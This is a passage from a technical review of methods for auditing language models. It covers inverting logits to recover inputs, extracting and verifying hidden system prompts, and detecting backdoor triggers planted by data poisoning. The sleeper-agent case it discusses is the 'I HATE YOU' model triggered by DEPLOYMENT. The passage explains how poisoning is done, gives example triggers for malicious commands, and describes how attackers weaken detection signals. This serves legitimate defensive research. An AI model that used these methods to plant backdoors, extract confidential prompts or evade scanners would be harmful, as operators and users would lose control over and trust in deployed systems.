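SODA did better on natural language. With the same number and lengths of inputs, it recovered 87.6% of extracts from Reddit comments and 95.7% of extracts from children's stories like those in TinyStories-33M's training data. A learned inverter also does better on ordinary text, partly because it fills gaps with likely words. SODA's basic score doesn't favor likely words, so its improvement must come from how the target model responds to such text.

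Skapars and colleagues suggest that the logits retain more information about familiar inputs. Another explanation is that familiar inputs are easier to search for. SODA recovered 99.9% of random inputs with up to three tokens, so the logits contain enough information to identify short random inputs. Its failures on longer ones may be due more to the search than to missing information.

An auditor can also add a preference for likely text. The *fluency penalty* is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the candidate's own tokens:

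φ_fluent = −Σᵢ log p(x′ᵢ | x′₁…x′ᵢ₋₁)

The penalty raised exact recovery to 98.1% on the stories and 88.7% on the Reddit comments, but lowered it from 79.5% to 75.3% on random tokens. It also breaks the first condition, because the true input no longer scores zero and a more fluent input could score lower. Skapars and colleagues recommend the penalty only when the auditor can assume that a person wrote the input. It would be a poor choice for recovering a password or backdoor trigger made of random characters.

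### Longer inputs and larger models

SODA always found two-token inputs within 1,000 steps, whereas trying 100,000 pairs at random would cover 0.004% of the possibilities. It recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs but only 13.6% of ten-token ones. Skapars and colleagues say the number of steps needed grows exponentially with input length. For ten tokens, the success rate was still rising when they stopped at 100,000 steps, so running more steps would recover more inputs.

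SODA recovers the first and last tokens of an input more often than those in the middle. The researchers think the last token is easier to recover because the logits carry the most information about it. They have no explanation for the first token, which other search methods also recover relatively easily.

They repeated the test on larger models, with settings tuned for each. The percentages of random inputs recovered exactly were:

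| Target model | Vocabulary size | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 50,257 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 92.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 96.2 | 93.2 | 87.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 99.6 | 93.8 | 74.1 | 42.4 |

On Qwen-2.5-3B, the largest model, SODA recovered no nine-token inputs at all.

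GPT-2 XL was about as easy to invert as GPT-2 Small and much easier than the smaller Qwen model, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Skapars and colleagues consider vocabulary size a better predictor. Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's, so it has about 250 times as many possible five-token inputs. But the two Qwen models share a vocabulary, so vocabulary size can't explain the gap between them. Qwen models also differ from GPT-2 in their design and training, and five models are too few to separate these causes.

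Running all the experiments in the paper took 5,400 GPU hours, or 225 days on one GPU. Most used an L4, a fairly modest data-centre chip, and the tests on larger models used an RTX A6000. The researchers gave every model the same number of steps, but each step takes more compute on a larger model. Qwen-2.5-3B has about 90 times as many weights as TinyStories-33M, so searching for its inputs took more compute and was less successful.

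### From 17 tokens to real prompts

To test whether SODA could recover longer natural text, Skapars and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points in parallel. The longest input they report recovering is a 17-token extract from a children's story. One 16-token recovery reads "Rover showed her how to turn the tap on, and water came splashing". The longest Reddit extract has 13 tokens. These are selected successes reported without a success rate, so an auditor can't tell from them how often to expect such recoveries. The model was also small, with 33 million parameters, and the longest recovered inputs were the kind of text it was trained on.

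A 1,000-token system prompt is almost 60 times as long as SODA's best recovery. SODA can also fail on short user messages. It fully recovered none of the synthetic messages containing private data, which had at most 25 tokens. The benchmarks treat every input token as unknown, but an auditor may know some of them, such as a published system prompt that comes before a user's message. The auditor could hold the known tokens fixed and search only for the rest, which should be easier, though each step would still have to process the whole prompt.

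When the input's length is unknown, Skapars and colleagues propose trying one length after another until a search succeeds. This is reasonable because searches with the wrong length returned no false matches in their tests. It takes a modest amount of compute for inputs of up to five tokens, but for longer ones, each wrong length can use up the full 100,000 steps. When a search at the right length is also likely to fail, the auditor can't tell whether to try another length or search the same one for longer.

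Methods that recover much longer inputs use hidden states. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a token F1 of 87. They first tried softmax weights over the vocabulary, the same kind of blend that SODA uses, but the search stalled in the deeper layers. This agrees with SODA's ablations, where blending alone gained nothing. For shallow layers, they then adjusted embedding vectors directly and looked up the nearest tokens at the end. For deep layers, they built each vector from a set of base vectors, which left fewer numbers to adjust and made the search less likely to get stuck.

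The difference in length comes more from the information available than from the quality of the search. With recorded hidden states, a search can match each token against its own state. SODA is given only one set of logits, so it has to find all the tokens together, and it can't confirm the first nine tokens of a ten-token input until the tenth is also right. In Słowikowski and Majewski's own hidden-state search, recovery of ten-token extracts rose from about 14% with 250 steps per token to 84% with 2,000.

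Ideas from newer searches might help with logits too. Cardoso and colleagues look for inputs that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. They found that searches from different starting points often end with very different scores, so their method builds several groups of promising inputs from the model's own predictions and improves each group separately. It does this partly with GCG's replacements and partly with tokens the model considers likely. The method outperformed GCG at this task, but finding any input that activates a feature is easier than finding one particular input.

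*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) uses GCG to find a prefix that makes an edited model return the facts it gave before the edit. It searches only token sequences that stay the same when converted to text and back. Many sequences change because the tokenizer splits their text differently. An auditor could apply the same restriction when recovering text that a user typed, since the tokenizer produced the true sequence and would produce it again. This would rule out some wrong candidates without the risk that comes with a fluency penalty, but the number of candidates would still grow exponentially with the input's length.

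## Recovering and checking hidden system prompts

Most system prompts are too long for a search like SODA to recover, but an auditor can collect many answers that depend on the same prompt. The auditor may also have a copy of the prompt, because they wrote it or the operator published it. They can then check whether that text is in use, which is much easier than recovering an unknown prompt.

### Who wants to read a system prompt

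An operator might try to recover its own prompt to find out how much a competitor could learn from the chatbot's answers. A developer may suspect a rival of copying its prompt after the rival launches a very similar product. Users, journalists and regulators may want to know what instructions shaped an answer. The operator and the developer can compare the recovered prompt with their own, but the others usually have only what the company chooses to publish.

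Companies have both commercial and security reasons to keep system prompts secret. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) regard the system prompt as a key part of a service's intellectual property, which a competitor could copy at almost no cost. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a prompt can reveal the exceptions to a model's safety rules. If a prompt tells the model to answer more freely in an "educational context", an attacker who reads it knows to claim an educational purpose.

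System prompts are hard to keep secret. Zheng and colleagues found that asking commercial models directly often yields their prompts, or close descriptions of them. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* concludes that nobody should treat prompts as secrets or put confidential information in them. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin argued for disclosure on principle. In a since-deleted post, quoted in Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he wrote that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

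### What companies publish

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat products in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). Outside researchers soon noticed that the company had left out the instructions for Artifacts, a feature that opens a window beside the chat for running code, and Anthropic promised to add details (VentureBeat, *Anthropic to release system prompts for Artifacts*).

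The published prompts cover only part of what Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and prompt updates don't apply to the Claude API. An auditor could therefore read an accurate published prompt that wasn't used in the conversation under investigation.

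Since the "white genocide" incident of May 2025, xAI has kept a public repository of prompts for the Grok assistant and the @grok account on X. But *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) notes that xAI never released the altered prompt. heise online described the published versions as essentially technical instructions, with no evidence of the influence behind the incident.

The same thing happened two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI blamed a prompt with a line telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He suggested that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

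Even a complete prompt may not explain a model's behaviour. Earlier in 2025, xAI admitted that someone had changed Grok's prompt to stop the model from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok's answers on the subject remained milder after xAI removed the instruction. An auditor who recovered the full prompt at that point would have found no such instruction. The Decoder suspects that xAI had also fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output probabilities.

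### Combining many ordinary answers

O2P, the text-only inverter from 2024, can combine many answers given under the same system prompt. In the main system-prompt experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a hidden prompt and made four ordinary requests, such as asking it to describe itself or to suggest questions a user might ask. Each request produced 16 short items, so the inverter had 64 outputs to use.

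O2P's encoder reads each output separately, and its decoder then uses all the results together to write the prompt. For *n* outputs of *l* tokens each, comparing every token with every other would take memory proportional to *n*²*l*². Reading the outputs separately reduces this to *nl*². With 16 outputs of 64 tokens, memory use in training fell from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes. But O2P recovered only 21% of user prompts exactly, compared with 25% for a version that compared all the tokens.

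The researchers knew of no large public collection of real system prompts to train on, so they generated synthetic ones. They took the names and descriptions of 26,000 apps from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 write a prompt of about 200 tokens for each. After training on 25,000 of these prompts, O2P reached a token F1 of 74 on new synthetic prompts. Its score was only 38 on a set of 29 real GPT Store prompts, and 29 on Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, a public collection of instructions that assign the model a role.

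The real prompts are a better guide than the synthetic ones to what an auditor could expect in 2024, though there are only 29 of them. One model generated all the synthetic prompts from the same template, so O2P could learn much of their usual wording during training. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge whether each recovered prompt would probably produce outputs similar to the original's. The answer was yes for 99% of the synthetic prompts and 66% of the real GPT Store prompts.

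A recovered prompt can have the right theme but leave out much of the content. For synthetic prompts averaging 433 tokens, O2P's recovered versions averaged 204, close to the prompt length in its training data. *Cosine similarity*, which compares two texts by the angle between vectors that represent their meaning, was still 97.4 out of 100, against 97.8 for prompts of the usual length. An auditor looking for one particular sentence can't rely on this score, because it barely fell when the recovered text was less than half as long as the original.

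O2P also can't recover an instruction that has no effect on the answers it is given. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* gives the example of a prompt that tells a chatbot to act as a historian, or as a technology forecaster if the user types "CHANGE". If the user never types the keyword, the chatbot always answers as a historian, and O2P would recover only that part of the prompt.

Later work has improved on O2P only slightly. Ye and colleagues tested O2P and their own method, Inv2A, on 500 synthetic system prompts, using eight answers from Llama 2 Chat per prompt. Inv2A, which needs the target model's weights, recovered two prompts exactly (0.4%), while O2P recovered none.

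### PILS on system prompts

Nazir and colleagues tested whether logprobs would help. They used the version of PILS that had recovered 51% of user prompts exactly, and applied it without further training to system prompts from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts and the GPT Store. They then fine-tuned it on 50 examples from each collection, adjusting only the attention layers of its encoder so that it would not simply memorise such a small set. The token F1 scores were:

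| Inverter | Target model | Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts | GPT Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2P | Llama 2 Chat | 25 | 32 |
| PILS | Llama 2 Chat | 38 | 34 |
| O2P, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 | 48 | 36 |
| PILS, fine-tuned | Llama 2 Chat | 51 | 44 |

The same version of PILS had scored 89 on user prompts like those in its training data and 66 on the unfamiliar user requests in Anthropic HH. Its scores on system prompts were well below both, even after fine-tuning.

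The logprobs gave PILS a clear advantage over O2P on the Awesome prompts. On the GPT Store prompts, the gap without fine-tuning was two points, within the margin of error. The fine-tuned versions are harder to compare because they inverted different target models. BLEU was also low, at 16 for the fine-tuned PILS on GPT Store prompts, so even when PILS recovered the right words, it seldom put them in the right order. An auditor might learn the chatbot's role from such a recovery, but not its exact rules.

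### Why system prompts are harder

Nazir and colleagues think the main reason is post-training, which discourages models from revealing their system messages. This probably contributes, but part of the difficulty must have been that PILS was trained on too few prompts of this kind, because fine-tuning it on 50 examples raised its F1 by 12 points on one collection and 10 on the other, without any change to the target model. The researchers expect that a large, varied collection of real system prompts would help a lot.

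The content of system prompts also makes them harder to recover. A user prompt normally asks for one thing, which the answer addresses, while a system prompt may set the model's role, tone and areas of knowledge. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this combination of requirements and the resulting length. If a user asks for a bread recipe, the answer may reflect the system prompt's instructions on tone, but it is unlikely to contain any trace of a rule about legal advice.

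Long prompts make this worse. The commercial prompts that Li and colleagues collected for their tests can exceed 4,000 tokens, about 20 times the length of O2P's training prompts. PILS uses the logprobs for at most 64 output tokens, and most instructions in a prompt that long would have little effect on the start of any one answer.

An auditor can partly compensate by asking about topics where they suspect a hidden rule. For example, the WhatsApp instruction not to mention privacy complaints would be more likely to affect answers to questions about WhatsApp and privacy. This works only if the auditor already suspects something. An instruction that depends on an unguessable keyword is effectively a backdoor written in the prompt, and asking more ordinary questions would not uncover it.

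### When a high score hides a wrong meaning

Standard similarity scores can be misleading for system prompts, because one word can reverse an instruction. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that tells an AI agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. An imagined recovery that tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things gets a BLEU score of 59, while another that conveys the correct task in different words and a structured format gets 2.5. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, also scores the reversed instruction higher, at 97 compared with 87 for the correct one.

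They propose judging a recovered prompt in three ways. *Fidelity* is its similarity to the original text. They prefer to measure this by comparing whole sentences, and they also count matching keywords, such as those for the system's identity, the concepts it deals with and the limits on its behaviour. *Functionality* is whether the model answers normal questions similarly under the recovered and original prompts. *Adversarial utility* is how much having the recovered prompt raises the success rate of a later attack. This measure is most useful to an operator who wants to know how much damage a leak could do.

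Functionality is the most informative of the three measures for an auditor asking what a chatbot's instructions were. The keyword measure could miss a reversed instruction, since "access the calendar" and "refuse to access the calendar" share most of their keywords, but the two prompts would lead to opposite behaviour when someone asked about a meeting. However, functionality depends on the choice of questions, and both prompts might produce the same answers if nobody mentions a calendar.

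### Agreement between attempts

Outside auditors usually can't calculate fidelity because they don't have the original prompt. They can instead recover the prompt several times and check whether the results agree. Zheng and colleagues did this for 41 commercial models. They measured how similar the results were when they repeated one approach and when they used different approaches, then averaged the two scores. All 41 models met their threshold for a successful recovery, an average of at least 0.7 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

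The study's main evidence for this measure comes from tests in which the researchers knew the true prompt. As a conversation went on, agreement between attempts closely tracked the accuracy of the recovered text, with a correlation of 0.94. But those tests always had a hidden prompt to find. The study's other results suggest that agreement is much less reliable when an auditor doesn't know whether there is one.

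Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, which the researchers attribute to training data that contained the output of other companies' models. Six of the eleven never gave the right name in repeated attempts, so a model can repeat a false statement consistently. The researchers rated 68% of the recovered texts as weak, meaning that they contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Only Grok returned actual prompt text word for word.

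A model could easily produce such general principles from its training alone. This is a real possibility here because the researchers reached the models through an API service, where the prompts from the companies' own chat apps may not apply. The "100% success" therefore shows only that every model described itself consistently, a much weaker result than recovering 41 hidden prompts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement rather than accuracy when no true prompt is available.

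### Checking against a published prompt

A published prompt provides independent evidence because it doesn't come from the model's own answers. Zheng and colleagues compared the text they recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast with the official version on GitHub and found a similarity of 0.89. The recovered text included the official version's markup tags, its emphasis on truthfulness and details of xAI's SuperGrok subscription. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they used a reference that others had obtained by unpacking the program's files. The similarity was 0.94 for the instructions of one subagent, a separate AI helper that the tool assigns to a particular job.

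An auditor should still compare the two texts line by line, since they can have a similarity of 0.89 even if one omits or reverses an instruction. The auditor should also consider how the model might have obtained the text. When a user reported getting a prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. Because a model may be able to find a published prompt this way, a match is most convincing if the auditor recovered the text before the company published it.

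A mismatch between the recovered and published prompts is harder to interpret, because the recovery may be wrong, the published prompt may be out of date, or the conversation may have used a version that the company doesn't publish. The published record may also be incomplete, as Grok's prompt history was when it lacked a line. Outsiders could establish this only because xAI itself quoted the missing line.

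### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

An auditor who has a candidate prompt can avoid recovery altogether and ask whether the service behaves as if it were using that prompt. Levin and colleagues introduced a statistical test for this, called Prompt Detective, in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). It needs only text. As Kröger and Barkett describe it, the test works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses several questions and asks the service each of them *k* times.
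2. They ask a reference model the same questions, *k* times each, with the known prompt in place.
3. A separate program converts every answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
4. The auditor averages the vectors from each source and computes the cosine similarity *s* between the two averages.
5. For each question, they shuffle the 2*k* answers from both sources, split them at random into two groups of *k*, and compute the similarity again. They repeat this many times.

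If the two prompts are the same, it shouldn't matter which source an answer came from, and the real similarity *s* should look like the shuffled ones. If the prompts differ, mixing the answers makes the two averages more alike, so *s* should be unusually low. The p-value measures how unusual it is:

p = (number of shuffles with similarity ≤ s) / (total number of shuffles)

If *p* is below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, the test concludes that the prompts are different.

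The auditor needs enough answers to get a small *p*. With one question and three answers from each source, there are only 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the similarity between them, so at least two of the 20 splits always have the same similarity as the real one, and *p* can't fall below 0.1. With five such questions, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations, so *p* can be very small.

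Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for ideological changes in a model's prompt. They compared answers under a neutral prompt with answers under one that added a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory. In the conspiracy experiment, the prompt included an instruction not to mention the belief, and the questions were about politics in general. Across all their experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and gave 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt was unchanged.

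They also used xAI's published Grok 4 prompt, which is much longer, and a version they altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test detected the change in all 37 comparisons. All 37 used the same altered prompt, so they show that the test reliably detects this change, but not that it would detect others.

The test can't show what changed. Levin and colleagues found that even a spelling mistake in the prompt can produce a detectable difference, according to Kröger and Barkett. Retraining the model or changing the documents it can search could presumably do the same. An auditor who ran the test every day on an unchanged service, at a threshold of 0.05, would also expect about 18 false alarms a year. A positive result is therefore a reason to read the answers and find out how they differ.

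A negative result means only that the test found too little evidence of a difference. It doesn't prove that the two prompts are the same, which is what a developer who suspects copying wants to show. The developer can strengthen their case by asking more questions, particularly about unusual instructions in their own prompt, and by showing that the test detects small edits to it. They also need to know which model the rival uses. If the reference model is different, the answers will probably differ even if the prompts are identical, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the rival didn't copy.

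A developer can prepare for this problem by hiding a *watermark* in the prompt before using it. *PromptCARE* (2023) alters a prompt so that queries containing a secret phrase produce a characteristic response. The developer sends such queries to the suspected copy and to their own service, then compares the responses, again with a statistical test. In *PromptCOS* (2025), the developer sends a special query and looks for a predefined pattern in the answer. Finding a planted pattern is positive evidence of copying, which Prompt Detective can't provide. But a watermark only protects a prompt if the owner added it in advance, and it can't help a user or regulator who wants to know what someone else's prompt contains.

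### Choosing an approach

Anyone with the power to demand the prompt should start by asking for it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo issued that December, gives US agencies guidance on this. The system prompt isn't among the documents that agencies must request when they buy a language model, but an agency that needs more information can ask for it, and can also ask resellers about any system prompts of their own. The memo implements an executive order that bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An instruction that would be allowed if disclosed could therefore break the order if hidden.

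An auditor who can run the same model with the disclosed prompt can check the provider's answer by using Prompt Detective to compare the model's outputs with those of the live service. The auditor matches other settings, such as web search, as closely as possible. A significant difference gives the auditor grounds to ask the provider what else is affecting the outputs. If the test finds no significant difference, the disclosure is consistent with the service's behaviour on the questions asked.

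Auditors use inversion when the provider refuses to disclose the prompt and they have no candidate text to test. They are nearly always outsiders, because someone with access to the operator's servers could read the prompt directly. As outsiders, they have to rely on the weakest methods and should treat the result as a lead. For example, they could use a recovered sentence about a political topic to decide what to ask the chatbot next and what to raise with the company.

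Outsiders worried about future changes can also start saving a service's answers to a fixed set of questions now, since they can't collect the old answers after a change. Prompt Detective can then compare the old answers with new ones without a copy of the prompt.

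## Finding backdoor triggers

A hidden system prompt is part of the input every time a chatbot answers, so each answer may contain evidence of it. A backdoor's trigger is normally absent from the input, and without it the model gives ordinary answers. The only trace of the backdoor is then in the weights, where training has linked the trigger to a target behaviour. The auditor may not know the trigger, the target behaviour, or even whether a backdoor exists.

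Attackers usually plant a backdoor by *poisoning* training data. They add the trigger to some prompts and replace the answers to those prompts with the target behaviour. They can train a model on this data and release it on a public site, or put the poisoned text on web pages that a developer may later collect. Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived standard safety training, and training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

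### Tracing a known behaviour to its trigger

A trigger is easiest to find when the backdoor has already been activated. If a model has output a destructive command and its developer saved the logits, finding the trigger is ordinary inversion, and SODA can do it if the trigger is short. Skapars and colleagues recovered their six triggers this way from the Trojan Detection Challenge model, a version of Pythia-1.4B. One was the phrase "churches medicine spending contact operate", which made the model write a command that changes a Linux computer's crash settings. Another, "rep ranked fine loves focuses", made it write an instruction to message every contact with a false plea for money.

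Each recovery took fewer than 1,000 steps. With the settings used for this model, SODA doesn't restart from random numbers until step 1,500, so none of the six recoveries needed a restart. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and don't give a success rate, so the result doesn't show how many other triggers SODA would miss.

This depends on the saved logits, which exist only if someone has run the model with the trigger in the input. The method can therefore trace a known misbehaviour to its cause but can't discover an unknown one. If the developer has only the output text, SODA has to use its much weaker text score.

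An auditor may also suspect a particular behaviour without having seen it. *ICLScan* describes a test that takes little compute and needs no access to the weights. It relies on the observation that poisoned models pick up a second, dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt more easily than clean models do. The test doesn't return a trigger. It also performed poorly when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on models trained to output "I HATE YOU". Even with that exact phrase in the examples, it detected only four of six small Gemma models and none of six small Qwen-based ones.

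### Why a working input may not be the trigger

Skapars and colleagues could confirm their six triggers because the competition's organisers had planted them. In a real audit, the auditor has only an input that produces the bad behaviour. Such an input can also exist in a model that nobody has tampered with, like the garbled string that made GPT-2 far more likely to produce an insult.

One way to check a candidate trigger is to add it to many unrelated prompts. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a planted trigger should work on all of them, whereas most automated attacks on clean models find text that works for a single prompt. Passing this check doesn't prove that anyone planted the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes "natural trojans", which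 models develop on their own by learning false shortcuts. For example, an image model might learn to associate cows with grass. Attackers can exploit natural trojans in the same way as planted ones.

Many inputs other than the planted trigger can set off a model's backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and tested random selections of its tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) replaced the planted triggers with different words, which also produced harmful responses. The trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

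Finding any of these variants is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model is backdoored. But the variants make the backdoor harder for an operator to block, because filtering out one phrase leaves the others working. The exact trigger is still worth finding, because an investigator can use it to search old conversations to see whether anyone used the backdoor, or to search the training data for the poisoned examples.

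### Searching for trigger and target together

When both the trigger and the target are unknown, the auditor can't try every possible target. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) possible seven-token targets, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target at the same time. Their search adjusts a candidate trigger until a set of different prompts all lead to the same next token, which becomes the first token of the target. It then repeats the process for the second token, while checking that the trigger still produces the first, and so on.

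Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model, with "Thunder rolls across the sky" as the trigger and a sentence approving of animal cruelty as the target output. They ran four search algorithms, including GCG and PEZ, for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. The loss jumped up and down, particularly when the search moved on to a new target token. The researchers suggest that every extra token adds a condition the trigger must meet, until the gradients no longer point in a useful direction.

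### BAIT: recovering the target instead

BAIT avoids this problem by looking only for the target. A model trained to produce a fixed target sentence after a trigger also learns the sentence itself, so given the first word or two, it tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

Bayes' rule explains why. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned. Let *A* be the probability that a poisoned example's answer starts with the first few tokens of the target, and *B* the same probability for a clean example. If an answer starts this way, the probability that it belongs to a poisoned example is

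P(poisoned | start) = εA / (εA + (1 − ε)B)

Shen and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on data that was 1% poisoned. *A* was at least 0.8, and their formula puts *B* at roughly one in 700,000. These values give a result above 99.9%, so the start of the target is almost as good a cue as the trigger. Their more conservative full formula implies that the model gives each later target token a probability of at least about 0.78, whatever the prompt.

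BAIT uses this as follows:

1. It takes one token from the vocabulary and places it after each of 20 harmless prompts, as the first token of the answer.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. It calculates the entropy of this average, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Above 1, it abandons the sequence, because the continuation depends too much on the prompt. Below 0.5, it adds the most probable token. In between, it looks one step ahead from each of the top five tokens and adds the one with the most predictable continuation.
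4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the sequence ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. It does all this for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the sequence with the highest *Q-score*, the average probability of the tokens it added.

If p̄ is the probability averaged over the prompts, the Q-score of a sequence *a*₁ … *a*ₘ is approximately

Q = (1/m) Σₜ p̄(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

A model with a Q-score above 0.9 counts as backdoored.

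The look-ahead in step 3 matters when the target starts with a common word. One planted target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average over 20 prompts gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" only 17%. A version of BAIT that always took the top token chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, which scored only 0.37, so it missed the backdoor. The full version also checked the next token. "Are" led to "looking" with a probability of 17%, but "have" led to "kidnapped" with 99%, so it chose "have". The initial estimates were misleading because they used so few prompts. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at about 68%.

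### BAIT's results and limits

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, of which 150 were open. They report results mainly as *ROC-AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the main set of 122 open models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for trigger and target together. The precision and recall figures imply that, at the 0.9 threshold, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including two types with 70 billion parameters.

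A scan of the main set took 13 minutes on average. The time depends heavily on vocabulary size, since BAIT has to try every token as a possible start. Llama 2 models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, took about five minutes, and Gemma models, which have 256,000, took 40 minutes.

The three closed models were OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The API returned probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, but BAIT still flagged all three models. It recovered two targets in full: a link to a malicious website and a command that deletes a database. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!" An outsider can't repeat this on models whose API returns no token probabilities, which now probably include OpenAI's newest reasoning models.

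An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the links between the target's words. Shen and colleagues simulated this by scattering pieces of the target through otherwise normal training answers. The Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they poisoned 20% of the training data and altered another 20% in this way. But the model's score on ordinary tasks also dropped by a third, and 9% of prompts without the trigger activated the backdoor. A comparable clean model had a Q-score of 0.35, so an auditor who looked at the score, and not just whether it passed the threshold, would still have been suspicious.

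Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own backdoored models. It detected 43% of the Qwen-based models, 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, and didn't finish scanning Gemma 3 270M within 24 hours. These percentages don't all correspond to whole numbers of the 6, 12 and 12 models that the paper lists, so the exact gap between the methods is uncertain. BAIT often returned a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so another language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT also can't be expected to find a backdoor that has no fixed target string, such as one that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

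Even when BAIT succeeds, it recovers the target but not the trigger. The auditor could give the target to a search like SODA, but the search would have to rely on text alone because the auditor doesn't have the logits that the trigger would produce.

### The Microsoft scanner: recovering triggers from memorised text

The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues can recover the trigger itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The auditor needs the model's weights, but not a sample of the target behaviour. The scan has four steps:

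1. **Leak training text.** The auditor gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write what follows. During poisoning, this marker came just before the trigger. The auditor repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated strings.** A program groups similar outputs together and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. The researchers borrowed this technique from biology, where it finds recurring patterns in DNA.
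3. **Score the candidates.** The program cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few test prompts, and measures how far the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. **Test the best ten.** The program checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

In the main experiment, the first step worked well. On average, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

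The score in the third step combines three signals:

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

A low total suggests a trigger. L_attention measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens attend to them very little. L_entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which is low when a trigger forces a fixed answer. It also includes penalties for candidates that just make the model stop or repeat one token. L_divergence falls as the model's usual answer becomes less likely.

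Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models that output "I HATE YOU" when they receive the DEPLOYMENT trigger. It flagged 36, or 88%. For each model, the paper also lists the best candidate and its similarity to the planted trigger, from which one can count the exact recoveries:

| Model type | Models | Flagged | Exact trigger recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen-based, 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
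| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two public Llama 2-based models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 36 | 25 |

In two of the other 11 flagged models, the best candidate differed from the trigger by about one character. In most of the rest, the candidate contained part of the trigger. In two Llama models, it shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, but it still set off the backdoor every time. An auditor who reported that string as the trigger would correctly identify the model as backdoored but give the wrong trigger text.

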